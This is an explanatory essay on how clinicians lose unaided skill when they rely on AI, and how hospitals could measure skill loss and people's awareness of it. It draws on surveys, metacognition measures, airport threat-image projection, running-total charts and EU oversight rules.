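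People notice a loss of skill much more easily when they can no longer finish a task. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An accountant who has forgotten how to do a task gets stuck and knows it, while an endoscopist who has become worse at finding polyps can still complete every colonoscopy.

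### What health workers fear

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Of these, 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling, or losing skills to AI. Wolters Kluwer sells information and software to health professionals, so it has a commercial interest in how they view AI.

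Scientific American reports these figures alongside the Polish study and suggests that the fear might be justified. The danger could be real, but the survey question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?" Nobody asked the respondents whether they had become worse at anything, and nobody tested them. A doctor can worry about deskilling in medicine and still think their own skills are as good as ever, and another can lose skill without worrying.

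Ipsos also surveyed 254 patients, and 68% of them were concerned about deskilling, almost the same share as among the nurses. The patients had no clinical skills of their own to lose, so the question has little to do with self-knowledge.

In a larger survey in 2026, the American Medical Association asked 1,163 US physicians how concerned they were that AI tools would lead to a loss of skills in three groups. This survey did separate physicians' worries about themselves from their worries about others.

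| Whose skills | Physicians who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of concern |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Their own | 28% |

Worrying most about trainees is reasonable, because they may never acquire a skill that AI performs for them. The difference between concern for colleagues and for oneself is more striking, because every physician is also somebody's colleague. It could mean that physicians underestimate the danger to themselves. But a physician at no special risk could still reasonably expect a few of 50 colleagues to lose skills. The question was about losses that AI might cause, so a physician who answered "not at all concerned" was not necessarily claiming that their skills were intact.

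Among physicians with more than 30 years in practice, 21% were worried about their own skills, compared with 35% of those with under 10 years. The more experienced group may use AI less, expect to retire before it makes much difference, or trust that long experience protects them. The endoscopists in Poland had an average of 28 years of experience, and their detection rate without AI still fell, though the cause is uncertain.

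## How to measure whether people notice the loss

The endoscopy studies measured doctors' skill without asking the doctors about it, while the surveys relied only on doctors' own reports. To measure whether people notice a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people and ask them about their skill, both before they start using AI and again months later.

### Two tests and two estimates

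Suppose a hospital group is about to introduce AI for reading mammograms. Researchers recruit 100 radiologists and randomly choose 50 to start using it now, while the other 50 work without it for a year. Before the AI arrives, each radiologist estimates how many of 100 test scans they will read correctly without help, then reads them. A year later, everyone makes a new estimate and reads 100 different scans of the same difficulty, again without AI. The scores below are invented.

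| Average out of 100 (invented) | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score before | 80 | 80 |
| Estimated score before | 84 | 84 |
| Actual score a year later | 68 | 77 |
| Estimated score a year later | 81 | 83 |
| Actual loss | 12 | 3 |
| Believed loss | 3 | 1 |
| Awareness gap | 9 | 2 |

The AI users' scores fell by 12 points but their estimates fell by only 3, so their overestimate grew by 9 points, from 4 at the start to 13 at the end.

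The comparison group has a gap of 2 points, although these radiologists never used AI. They may have forgotten the signs of rare cancers they hadn't seen all year, and people underestimate ordinary forgetting, as the skill-decay experiments showed. The second set of scans might also have been slightly harder than the first, which would look like a loss of skill in both groups. Subtracting the comparison group's gap corrects for both effects and leaves 7 points the researchers can attribute to working with AI.

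Of those 7 points, 6 arise because the AI users lost more skill, and only 1 because they noticed a smaller share of their loss. The comparison group noticed a third of its loss and the AI group a quarter. If the AI users had also noticed a third, their gap would have been 8 points, still 6 more than the comparison group's. The two parts need different remedies, since practice would reduce the loss and feedback would help people notice it.

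Macnamara and colleagues hypothesize that people who keep working with a tool notice a smaller share of their loss than people who stop doing the task altogether. To test this, researchers could add a group of radiologists who spend the year in management and read no scans. If this group also lost 12 points but believed they had lost 8, the lack of an obvious break would be a likely reason why the AI users noticed so little.

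The result for any one radiologist would be very uncertain. The standard error of a fall from 80 to 68 correct answers out of 100 is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.06, or 6 points. A radiologist who had lost 12 points could appear to have lost anything from 0 to 24. Averaging over 50 radiologists reduces this error to about 1 point, so the study could measure the gap only for a group.

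### What recent studies lack

Several studies published in 2025 and 2026 have some of the parts of this design.

| Study | Unaided test before AI | Unaided test afterwards | People judged their own unaided skill | Comparison group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues (colonoscopy, Poland) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues (colonoscopy, Norway) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
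| Wu and colleagues (logic puzzles) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (second fractions experiment) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maier and colleagues (fractions) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues (school maths) | Earlier grades only | Yes | On a five-point scale | Yes |
| Fernandes and colleagues (law-school test) | No | No, for the AI users | Yes | In the second study |

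The experiments by Wu and by Liu lacked only self-estimates, which the researchers could have collected with a question or two. But their participants used AI for 20 minutes or less, which is too short for an established skill to fade. The endoscopists worked with AI for months, but that study would have needed a comparison group as well as the questions. The skill-decay experiments included both tests and people's predictions, but none of the participants used AI.

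Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviewed research up to March 2026 and also found that several studies cover only part of the process. Koch still concludes that AI can make people's self-assessments less accurate. This conclusion is based mainly on the law-school experiments, but in the second of those, people working alone overestimated themselves just as much. Koch also suggests that students who relied on a chatbot lost the signal that would have shown them how far their own skill had declined. This is plausible, but the maths experiment in Turkey measured neither the decline nor the signal.

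### How well people judge their abilities in general

Even without AI, people's opinions of their own skill are only loosely related to how skilled they are. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviews 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam or an observed consultation. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and 7 showed a positive relationship. In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine. When an interviewer asked them to explain the terms, their explanations rarely matched their ratings and never exceeded them.

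That count may make doctors look worse than they are, because many of the studies were small. A study of 50 doctors has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.22, so small studies would often miss a weak relationship.

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combines 22 meta-analyses covering many kinds of ability and reports an average correlation of 0.29 between self-evaluation and performance. The average for medical skills was 0.22, and the averages ranged from 0.09 for reading other people's nonverbal signals to 0.63 for skill in a language. If self-ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that about 59% of the people who rate themselves above average are above average, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

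Later reviews found similar results. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a moderate correlation between people's estimates of their intelligence and their test results. The correlation was higher among students, possibly because they get regular feedback. According to *Verifying learning success*, meta-analyses found that medical students assessed themselves with moderate accuracy, became more accurate during their training, and had no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate themselves.

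These correlations show how well self-ratings rank people against each other, not whether people notice changes in themselves. A radiologist may not know how they compare with others but still notice that they now hesitate over scans they used to find easy.

Zell and Krizan also found that people judge themselves more accurately when the question is specific and the task is familiar, simple and objectively scored. This is a good reason to ask radiologists how many of 100 scans they will read correctly, rather than how good they are at reading scans.

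### Knowing one's level and knowing which answers are right

Researchers could also measure the radiologists' metacognitive sensitivity by asking how confident they are about each scan.

In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) describe someone who gets 60% of answers right and is 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong. This person is overconfident but can tell which answers to check. Someone else who also gets 60% right, but is 60% confident of every answer, judges their overall accuracy correctly but cannot tell which answers to check.

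Researchers who combine everything into one number can miss this difference. The Brier score is the average squared distance between a person's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The first person's score is

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.262,

and the second person's is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.240.

The second person looks slightly better, although only the first would know which scans to show a colleague.

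Sensitivity is harder to measure when skill changes. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures and found that gamma, the statistic Cosentino and colleagues used with Alzheimer's patients, rises sharply when a task gets easier. If radiologists lose skill, the same scans become harder for them, and their gamma would probably fall even if their ability to judge their own accuracy had not declined.

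Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") in 2012. Maniscalco explains in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* that the measure is meant to account for how task performance affects what we can learn from people's confidence.

The calculation starts from d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart. Suppose a radiologist marks 84% of cancerous scans and 16% of healthy ones as showing cancer. A function called z converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Subtracting the second position from the first gives a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A radiologist who marked the same share of cancerous and healthy scans would have a d′ of 0.

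We can then use the model to calculate how informative this radiologist's confidence could be. The model assumes that each scan leaves an impression somewhere between "clearly healthy" and "clearly cancer", and that people are confident when the impression is far from the middle. If someone with a d′ of 2 makes full use of these impressions and is confident about 59% of their right answers, the model predicts that they will be confident about 14% of their wrong ones.

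Researchers then look at the confidence the radiologist reported. Suppose it was high for 59% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones. The model predicts this pattern for someone with a d′ of 1 who makes full use of their impressions, so the radiologist's meta-d′ is 1. Dividing this by their actual d′ of 2 gives a metacognitive efficiency of 0.5. This means half of the evidence behind the radiologist's decisions was lost when they judged their confidence.

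| Radiologist (invented) | d′ | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | meta-d′ | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 59% | 14% | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 59% | 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 59% | 36% | 1 | 1.0 |

B's and C's confidence is equally informative, but B's could be more so given B's skill, while C is less skilled and already gets as much out of their impressions as anyone could. If A lost skill and became like C, A would find it harder to tell which scans to show a colleague, even though nothing had gone wrong with A's self-monitoring. Fleming and Lau describe the extreme case, in which a person who is purely guessing cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones because they got the right ones by chance.

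### How many scans the test needs

Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, which here means 100 scans in each test. To see how much of a score is noise, Rahnev calculated each measure separately from people's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. The correlation between the two results averaged only 0.42 across the measures with 50 trials. It rose to 0.86 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 200, and more trials added little after that.

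But people's scores also vary from day to day. In the one dataset with several days of testing, which covered 70 people, the reliability of metacognitive efficiency between days was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, where 1 means perfectly stable scores. A hospital therefore couldn't use efficiency to decide whether one radiologist's self-monitoring had worsened. Average confidence was much more stable, with a reliability above 0.86, so a change in someone's overall confidence is easier to detect than a change in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

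Dividing by d′ also overcorrects slightly. Rahnev found that efficiency tends to be a little higher on harder tasks, so a small rise in efficiency after a loss of skill wouldn't show that people had gained insight.

The scans have to be about equally difficult, and the radiologist has to choose between two answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Because cancer is rare in screening, the test would also need far more cancers than radiologists see in a normal day, which could make them more alert and hide lapsed habits.

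### What could distort the results

People's standards may change between the two estimates. Suppose a radiologist rates their skill as 8 out of 10 before using AI and 7 a year later. They may think they have become worse, or they may have watched the AI find small tumours and now expect more of a good radiologist. Asking radiologists to estimate how many scans they would read correctly largely avoids this problem. Researchers could also show everyone the same worked examples before each estimate, so that they picture the same test each time. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, a systematic review, suggests that watching benchmark videos may help doctors judge themselves more accurately, especially if they have little experience of the skill.

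Asking people at the end how good they were a year ago would also hold the standard constant, but people tend to remember their past results as better than they were, even when they received clear feedback. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studied store managers at a food and drink chain that ranked them every quarter. The managers' bonuses depended on their rank, and they discussed the results with a senior manager. About two months after the managers learned their rank, the researchers offered them $1.50 for recalling it to within 10 places. Of the managers, 56% remembered a better rank than they had achieved and 24% remembered a worse one. On average, they placed themselves more than 30 ranks too high.

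The best managers remembered their ranks accurately, while those further down made more mistakes, mostly in their own favour. The lowest-ranked managers could hardly remember a rank worse than their real one, but the pattern remained when the researchers left out the bottom fifth. Managers who remembered their ranks as better than they were were also more likely to be overconfident about their next result. Managers with at least two years of experience were about as overconfident as newer ones, despite the feedback they had received.

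Radiologists who remember their past scores as higher than they were could distort the awareness gap in either direction. Someone who scored 80 but remembers 88 might correctly estimate that they would now score 68, and say that they have lost 20 points when they have lost 12. Someone else with the same scores and the same memory might base their present estimate on the 88, put it at 86, and say that they have lost only 2. Researchers should therefore record each estimate when people make it, and calculate the believed loss from those records.

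Researchers should also withhold the first test scores from participants until the end of the study, unless a score is so low that patients could be in danger. A radiologist who estimated 84 and then learned that they had scored 80 would judge later changes from 80. If they estimated 81 a year later, they might think they had improved, even though their estimate had fallen by 3 points.

The tests can also change what researchers are trying to measure, because they give people unaided practice and a chance to see how they are doing. In *Bridging Self‐Assessment Gaps*, nursing students rated their own competence before and after a practical exam. The correlation between their ratings and their exam scores was 0.19 before the exam and 0.35 after it. Repeated testing may have a similar effect. In *Correspondence between practitioners’ self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing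 treatment integrity ratings*, the weak link between self-ratings and independent ratings of people practising a counselling method grew somewhat stronger over time, whether or not their supervision included objective feedback.

Researchers should therefore collect each estimate before the test and let some randomly chosen members of both groups skip the first test. Random assignment means the AI group and the comparison group should start with the same average overestimate, so researchers can calculate the difference between them from the final results alone. In the invented example, the AI users overestimated by 13 points at the end and the comparison group by 6, which gives the same 7-point difference as before. If AI users who skipped the first test overestimated by more than 13 points, taking that test probably made the others more realistic.

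Heavy AI users may refuse to be tested without it, as METR found with programmers. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting people before they get the AI and holding the tests during paid working hours. They should also report how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose 10 of the 50 AI users drop out and the other 40 have lost 12 points on average. The average loss for all 50 is 9.6 points if the missing 10 lost nothing, and 15.6 if they lost 30 points each. The researchers can narrow this range by checking the dropouts' first test scores and AI usage logs.

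Colleagues' opinions are a poor substitute for a test, because colleagues mostly see work done with AI. Suppose a radiologist reads 93% of scans correctly with AI and 68% without it. A colleague who sees only the assisted work rates the radiologist 9 out of 10, and the radiologist gives themselves an 8. Clinicians use a discrepancy score with dementia patients that compares the patient's self-rating with someone else's rating of them. By that score the radiologist would seem too modest, but both ratings are too high for how well the radiologist reads scans without AI.

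When the diagnosis is known, researchers can score the unaided work against it without involving colleagues. For skills without a single right answer, such as choosing a surgical technique, they need colleagues' ratings. Colleagues could rate recordings of unaided operations from both years, without knowing who performed them or when.

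## Warning signals that do not depend on self-report

A hospital that already uses AI cannot wait for a year-long study to find out whether its doctors are losing skill, so it needs warning signs it can collect during ordinary work. Asking the doctors is not enough. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed, and often play down the decay they do know about.

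### Six signals compared

Hospitals, employers, regulators and professional bodies could watch any of the following.

| Signal | What it detects | How soon | Causes of false alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work | Loss of unaided skill, including lapsed habits | Nearly two years for one endoscopist, about two months for a group of 19 | Changes in patients or workload | Some patients go without AI |
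| Seeded cases with known answers | Failure to find what the AI has not marked | After 100 to 300 cases per person | Unusually hard cases | Making realistic cases and keeping them out of patients' records |
| A judgement recorded before the AI's appears | Loss of unaided skill | When the true diagnoses are known | Careless first answers | Extra time on every case |
| Agreement with wrong AI advice | Overreliance on the AI | Slowly, if the AI is rarely wrong | Cases that would fool anyone | Finding out when the AI was wrong |
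| Time spent checking | Less effort | Within weeks | Growing expertise, easier cases | Little money, but staff may resent it |
| Gap between predicted and actual unaided scores | Unawareness of a loss | At the second test | A harder test | One extra question per test |

Scheduled unaided work is the most direct of these signals, and airlines already use something like it in their recurrent pilot checks. It can reveal a lapsed habit as well as a lost ability, provided the unaided days feel like ordinary days rather than an exam.

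A seeded case, such as an old scan with a known tumour, measures a radiologist's unaided skill only if the AI leaves the tumour unmarked. If the AI marks it, the hospital learns how well the radiologist and the AI work together, which it already knew. Radiology departments can add old scans to the day's list fairly easily. Endoscopists would have to watch recordings, because a polyp cannot be added to a live colonoscopy.

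If the radiologist reads each scan and saves an answer before the AI's marks appear, the hospital can measure unaided skill without withholding AI from any patient. Every case adds data, so results build up quickly, although a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI miss may not be discovered for a year or more. In the meantime, the hospital can count how often the radiologist needed the AI's help to find a confirmed cancer. The main weakness is that radiologists who know the marks are coming may rush the first reading and appear less skilled than they are. This is still probably the best everyday signal for a radiology department, because it also gives radiologists regular practice at reading scans without AI.

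Doctors can accept wrong AI advice at high rates. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestions were wrong. But the acceptance rate becomes a weaker warning signal as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors from which to estimate it. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist accepts 10 of those errors. The radiologist's true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. If the radiologist would have made 6 of the 10 errors alone, only 4 are due to the AI. The rate also doesn't show whether the radiologist has lost skill or stopped using it.

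In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinics track how doctors interact with AI over time, since excessive reliance could be a sign of deskilling. Their interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists show why the time a doctor spends checking alerts is hard to interpret. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career ones learned to ignore false alerts, which can number more than 25 per colonoscopy, and most late-career ones stopped using the system. An endoscopist who spends less time on alerts may therefore have become more careless or more discerning. A hospital could use a sudden drop in checking time to decide whose skills to test, but the drop alone would not show that those skills had declined.

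The gap between predicted and actual scores is the only signal in the table that shows whether people have noticed a loss. The predictions are self-reports, but the hospital checks them against a test. If the gap grows from one test to the next, the hospital can't count on staff to ask for help when they need it.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have used seeded cases for years through Threat Image Projection, which inserts pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real bombs are so rare in luggage that an airport could never measure how well its screeners find them from real cases alone, and people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see.

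Airports typically add fictional weapons to the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button. If the weapon is fictional, a message appears at once and the screener inspects the image again with the weapon removed. Otherwise, staff examine the real bag. The system also records every fictional weapon that the screener misses. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate, the share of fictional weapons they find, falls below a threshold.

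Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so the hit rates reflected unaided skill. They measured reliability much as Rahnev did, by comparing two halves of each person's results. They treat 0.7 as the minimum for rough comparisons and 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining.

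| Reliability | Fictional weapons needed per screener, first half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had not seen enough fictional weapons for their performance to be measured with a reliability of 0.8. They needed to see more than before because the average hit rate had risen above 90%, which left little difference between good and very good screeners. Screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have come to recognise the airport's images, in which case a rising hit rate could hide a loss of skill. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* had already recommended a large image library and plenty of data per screener in 2005.

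To check whether the hit rates reflected real detection, Buser and colleagues used 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher hit rates did better in these tests. The odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones, so an airport should not assume that a screener with a 90% hit rate would find 90% of real bombs.

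Some fictional weapons are easier to find because they look wrong. A projected bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners inspect 600 images from an airport. About one image in six had such a flaw. Odd angles made weapons easier to spot, but seeming to pass through objects had no clear effect. The effect on the overall results was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the odd angles.

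A bigger weakness for measuring skill is that the system at the airport Buser and colleagues studied gave no usable false-alarm rate. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. A hospital could avoid this problem by also counting how often each radiologist flags scans that turn out to be healthy.

The airport figures suggest what a hospital could detect. If a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year and 2% of them are seeded cancers, the hospital gets 100 results a year for that radiologist. As with the 100-scan tests, these would reveal only a large fall in the radiologist's hit rate. For ten radiologists together, the difference in hit rate between two years would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

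### A running total for colonoscopies

An endoscopy clinic that switches its AI off on some days can track its results on those days with a cumulative sum chart, a running total that rises when results look worse than before and falls when they look as good. The clinic chooses in advance the size of change it wants to detect, such as the fall in Poland from 28.4% to 22.4% in the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma.

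A colonoscopy without an adenoma is slightly more likely if the endoscopist's rate has fallen, by a factor of 0.776/0.716. A colonoscopy with an adenoma is less likely, by a factor of 0.224/0.284. The chart uses the natural logarithms of these factors:

- no adenoma: ln(0.776/0.716) ≈ +0.080
- at least one adenoma: ln(0.224/0.284) ≈ −0.237

The total starts at zero and can't go below it. If an endoscopist finds nothing in two patients, an adenoma in the third and nothing in the fourth, the total after each patient is 0.080, 0.160, 0 and 0.080. Without this limit, a good year would build up a large negative total, and the endoscopist could then do badly for months before the chart showed it.

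At the old rate, the total tends to fall by 0.010 per colonoscopy and so stays near the floor. At the lower rate it tends to rise, by

0.776 × 0.080 − 0.224 × 0.237 ≈ 0.009

per colonoscopy. If the clinic sounds the alarm when the total reaches 3, a steady rise would take roughly 300 colonoscopies. The average wait is somewhat shorter, about 230, because the floor cancels part of each run of good luck. At the pace of the endoscopists in Poland, who each did about 34 colonoscopies without AI in three months, that is still 20 months.

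A lower threshold would detect a decline earlier but cause more false alarms. With a threshold of 3, an endoscopist whose rate had not changed would set off a false alarm about once every 1,900 colonoscopies. This assumes the clinic knows the earlier rate exactly, which it rarely does for one doctor. If the endoscopist's true rate had been 25% all along, false alarms would occur about once every 500 colonoscopies.

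### What pooling doctors gains and hides

The 19 endoscopists in Poland did 648 colonoscopies without AI in those three months. If the clinics put all of these on one chart, they could raise the threshold to 5. The average wait would then be about 450 colonoscopies, or two months of the group's work, and a false alarm would come only about once in six years.

The pooled chart works well if everyone's skill declines together, but it is slow to detect a decline in only a few people. If 3 of the 19 endoscopists lost 12 points each and the others lost nothing, the pooled rate would fall by less than 2 points, to 26.5%. The chart tends to rise only when the rate is below 25.3%, so the clinics would wait more than a year on average for an alarm, and they would still not know which three endoscopists needed help.

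Something similar may have happened in the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues. The less experienced group found polyps of 5 mm or more in a larger share of patients after the AI was removed than before, yet one member's rate fell from 46.2% to 37.2%. That fall could be due to chance, but the pooled figure doesn't show it. A clinic could use individual charts to choose whom to test with recorded colonoscopies, and the pooled chart to judge whether the AI is causing a general problem.

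A change in patients can also look like a change in skill on a chart. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, endoscopists found such polyps in 56% of patients who came for follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. An endoscopist who took over a clinic for inflammatory bowel disease would soon set off the alarm, even with unchanged skill. To prevent this, the clinic can set a separate expected rate for each kind of patient.

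### Withholding AI for the sake of a test

Suppose a clinic tests its doctors on 300 colonoscopies without AI. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 points, as randomised trials suggest it does on average, about 24 of the 300 patients would leave with their adenomas undetected because of the test. Most of these growths would be small, and many would never become cancer, but a patient might still reasonably object to being examined without AI.

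Working without AI for a time may reduce detection much less than estimated. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in which AI did not improve detection in routine practice. The weaker the evidence that a tool helps, the more easily a clinic can justify working without it for a time.

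In Norway, a regional ethics committee approved the trial, and the endoscopists consented to the use of their data. The results came from a national quality registry, which informs patients in writing and lets them opt out but does not need their consent. Opting out of a registry does not let patients choose whether their doctor uses AI, so a clinic that withholds AI to test its staff should tell patients and let them refuse.

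Clinics can often test doctors' unaided skill without depriving patients of the AI's help. A radiologist can commit to an answer before seeing the AI's marks, and an endoscopist can inspect a stretch of bowel alone and then again with the AI on. The second inspection takes extra time, so clinics might do it only for a sample of patients. Where a missed finding could kill someone within hours, as with bleeding in the brain, hospitals should test doctors on old scans, much as pilots practise dangerous failures in simulators. The results will be less realistic because the doctors will know it is a test.

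Not testing doctors without AI also raises an ethical problem. If the AI fails, patients depend on doctors whose unaided skill nobody has checked for years, and the patients have not agreed to that risk either.

### Whether unaided skill still matters

This effort would be wasted if unaided skill no longer mattered. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. Once an AI reads scans better than any radiologist, a hospital might not care how well its radiologists read them without help. Mori and colleagues note that doctors may debate whether AI systems that robustly outperform people will still need human involvement.

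The usual reply is that people still have to catch the AI's errors and work through outages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot take over from a failing system without solid knowledge of the task. It draws on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

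The strength of this reply depends on how good the AI is. An example is the hypothetical radiologist from earlier, whose unaided detection rate falls from 80% to 65%, who accepts all of the AI's correct marks, and whose misses are unrelated to the AI's.

| The AI alone finds | Extra cancers missed per 1,000 while the AI works | Extra cancers missed per 1,000 if the AI is down 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
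| 90% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 1.5 |

With the weakest AI, the radiologist is most useful for catching its errors, so losing that skill does serious harm. With the best AI, nearly all the harm comes from outages, and the hospital might do better to buy a backup system than to retrain its radiologists. The objection is therefore partly right, and it gets stronger as AI improves. But the table assumes that the hospital knows how well its AI performs on its own patients, which would be harder to find out without radiologists who can read scans independently.

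The figures also assume that radiologists look for tumours the AI has not marked. If they have stopped looking, their skill makes no difference until the AI breaks down. A hospital should therefore decide what its staff need to be able to do before it chooses a test. Seeded cases are the better test if staff have to catch the AI's errors, but the hospital can test them on a full list with the AI switched off if they only have to cope with outages.

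### Why a fairly good AI may be the riskiest

The danger may be greatest while AI is good enough to trust but still makes mistakes. In the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor explain a model from their working paper with James Siderius. In the model, people stay alert when the AI is predictably bad because they know they have to check it, and they can safely stop checking if it is perfect. In between, checking feels like wasted effort, and employees don't bear the full consequences of the errors they let through, so they disengage and gradually lose the skill needed to spot those errors.

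In the model, a better AI can lower a firm's profits in this middle range, because employees are more tempted to stop checking and the firm has to pay them more to stay alert. Making a lost skill easier to relearn can also backfire if people put off practising, thinking they can catch up later. Shumsky and Taylor advise firms to test whether employees can still spot errors, instead of judging only the finished work.

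Other models place the danger elsewhere. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), learning is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is a probability that describes the AI's reliability. Workers learn most when the AI works half the time, because they then see enough good output to learn from and get enough practice at coping with failures. This model and the Tuck model could both be right, since the Tuck model is about whether people bother to check, while this one is about how much they can learn if they stay involved. Workers may learn most from an AI of middling reliability, but if it is reliable enough to be tempting, they may also be most tempted not to check its work.

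*The Institutional Window* uses a related model to calculate how much work people must do themselves to keep their skill. In its simplest version, people learn from cases they work on when the AI fails, and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. The smallest share of cases that keeps skill constant is

h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is now the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. In an extended version, people also learn by checking output that is correct. The table assumes that learning is ten times as fast as forgetting.

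| The AI fails in | Share of cases people must work on, if they learn only from failures | If checking correct output teaches half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 17% | 12% |
| 10% of cases | 50% | 15% |
| 1% of cases | 91% | 17% |

If people learn only from failures, a very reliable AI would have to go almost unused to preserve their skill, but if careful checking also teaches them something, the problem nearly disappears. These models are mathematical arguments, not measurements, so they can't be used to determine whether checking an AI's work maintains skill. The study of inexperienced readers under AI suggestions gives some reason to doubt that it does. Until this is known, hospitals should retest unaided skill after a major upgrade of their AI, when assisted results are likely to look better than ever.

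### What the rules require

None of the main European rules on the use of AI requires anyone to measure unaided skill. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, to enable people to oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

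A regulator could read "competence" as including the ability to do the task without AI. But the article does not require even one test of that ability, so a hospital might comply by relying on qualifications a doctor earned before AI arrived. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises their own automation bias.

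The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, also postponed the obligations in both articles without changing the articles' wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A type and model of system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission may limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

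The same regulation weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Organisations that provide or use AI must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason is that a stricter duty especially burdened smaller firms. Even the stricter duty would not have protected unaided skill, because a radiologist can understand how an AI system fails and still be unable to find the tumour it missed.

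The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's AI curriculum, by Mori and colleagues, recommends that clinics monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. This is the last of six statements, which rest on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies, and 92% of voters supported it. A clinic could follow it fully without measuring unaided skill again, because once AI is in routine use, the clinic's ordinary figures show assisted performance. The accompanying text adds that a period without AI "might also be needed" to see how it has affected endoscopists' own ability, and that clinics may consider withdrawing the AI if it has unwanted effects. However, the society says its position statements are educational and are not rules.

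European regulators could require extra training when measured performance drops, as they already do in aviation security. Airport screeners must take extra training if their detection rate for fictional weapons falls below a set threshold, even if they haven't noticed any decline in their own skill.
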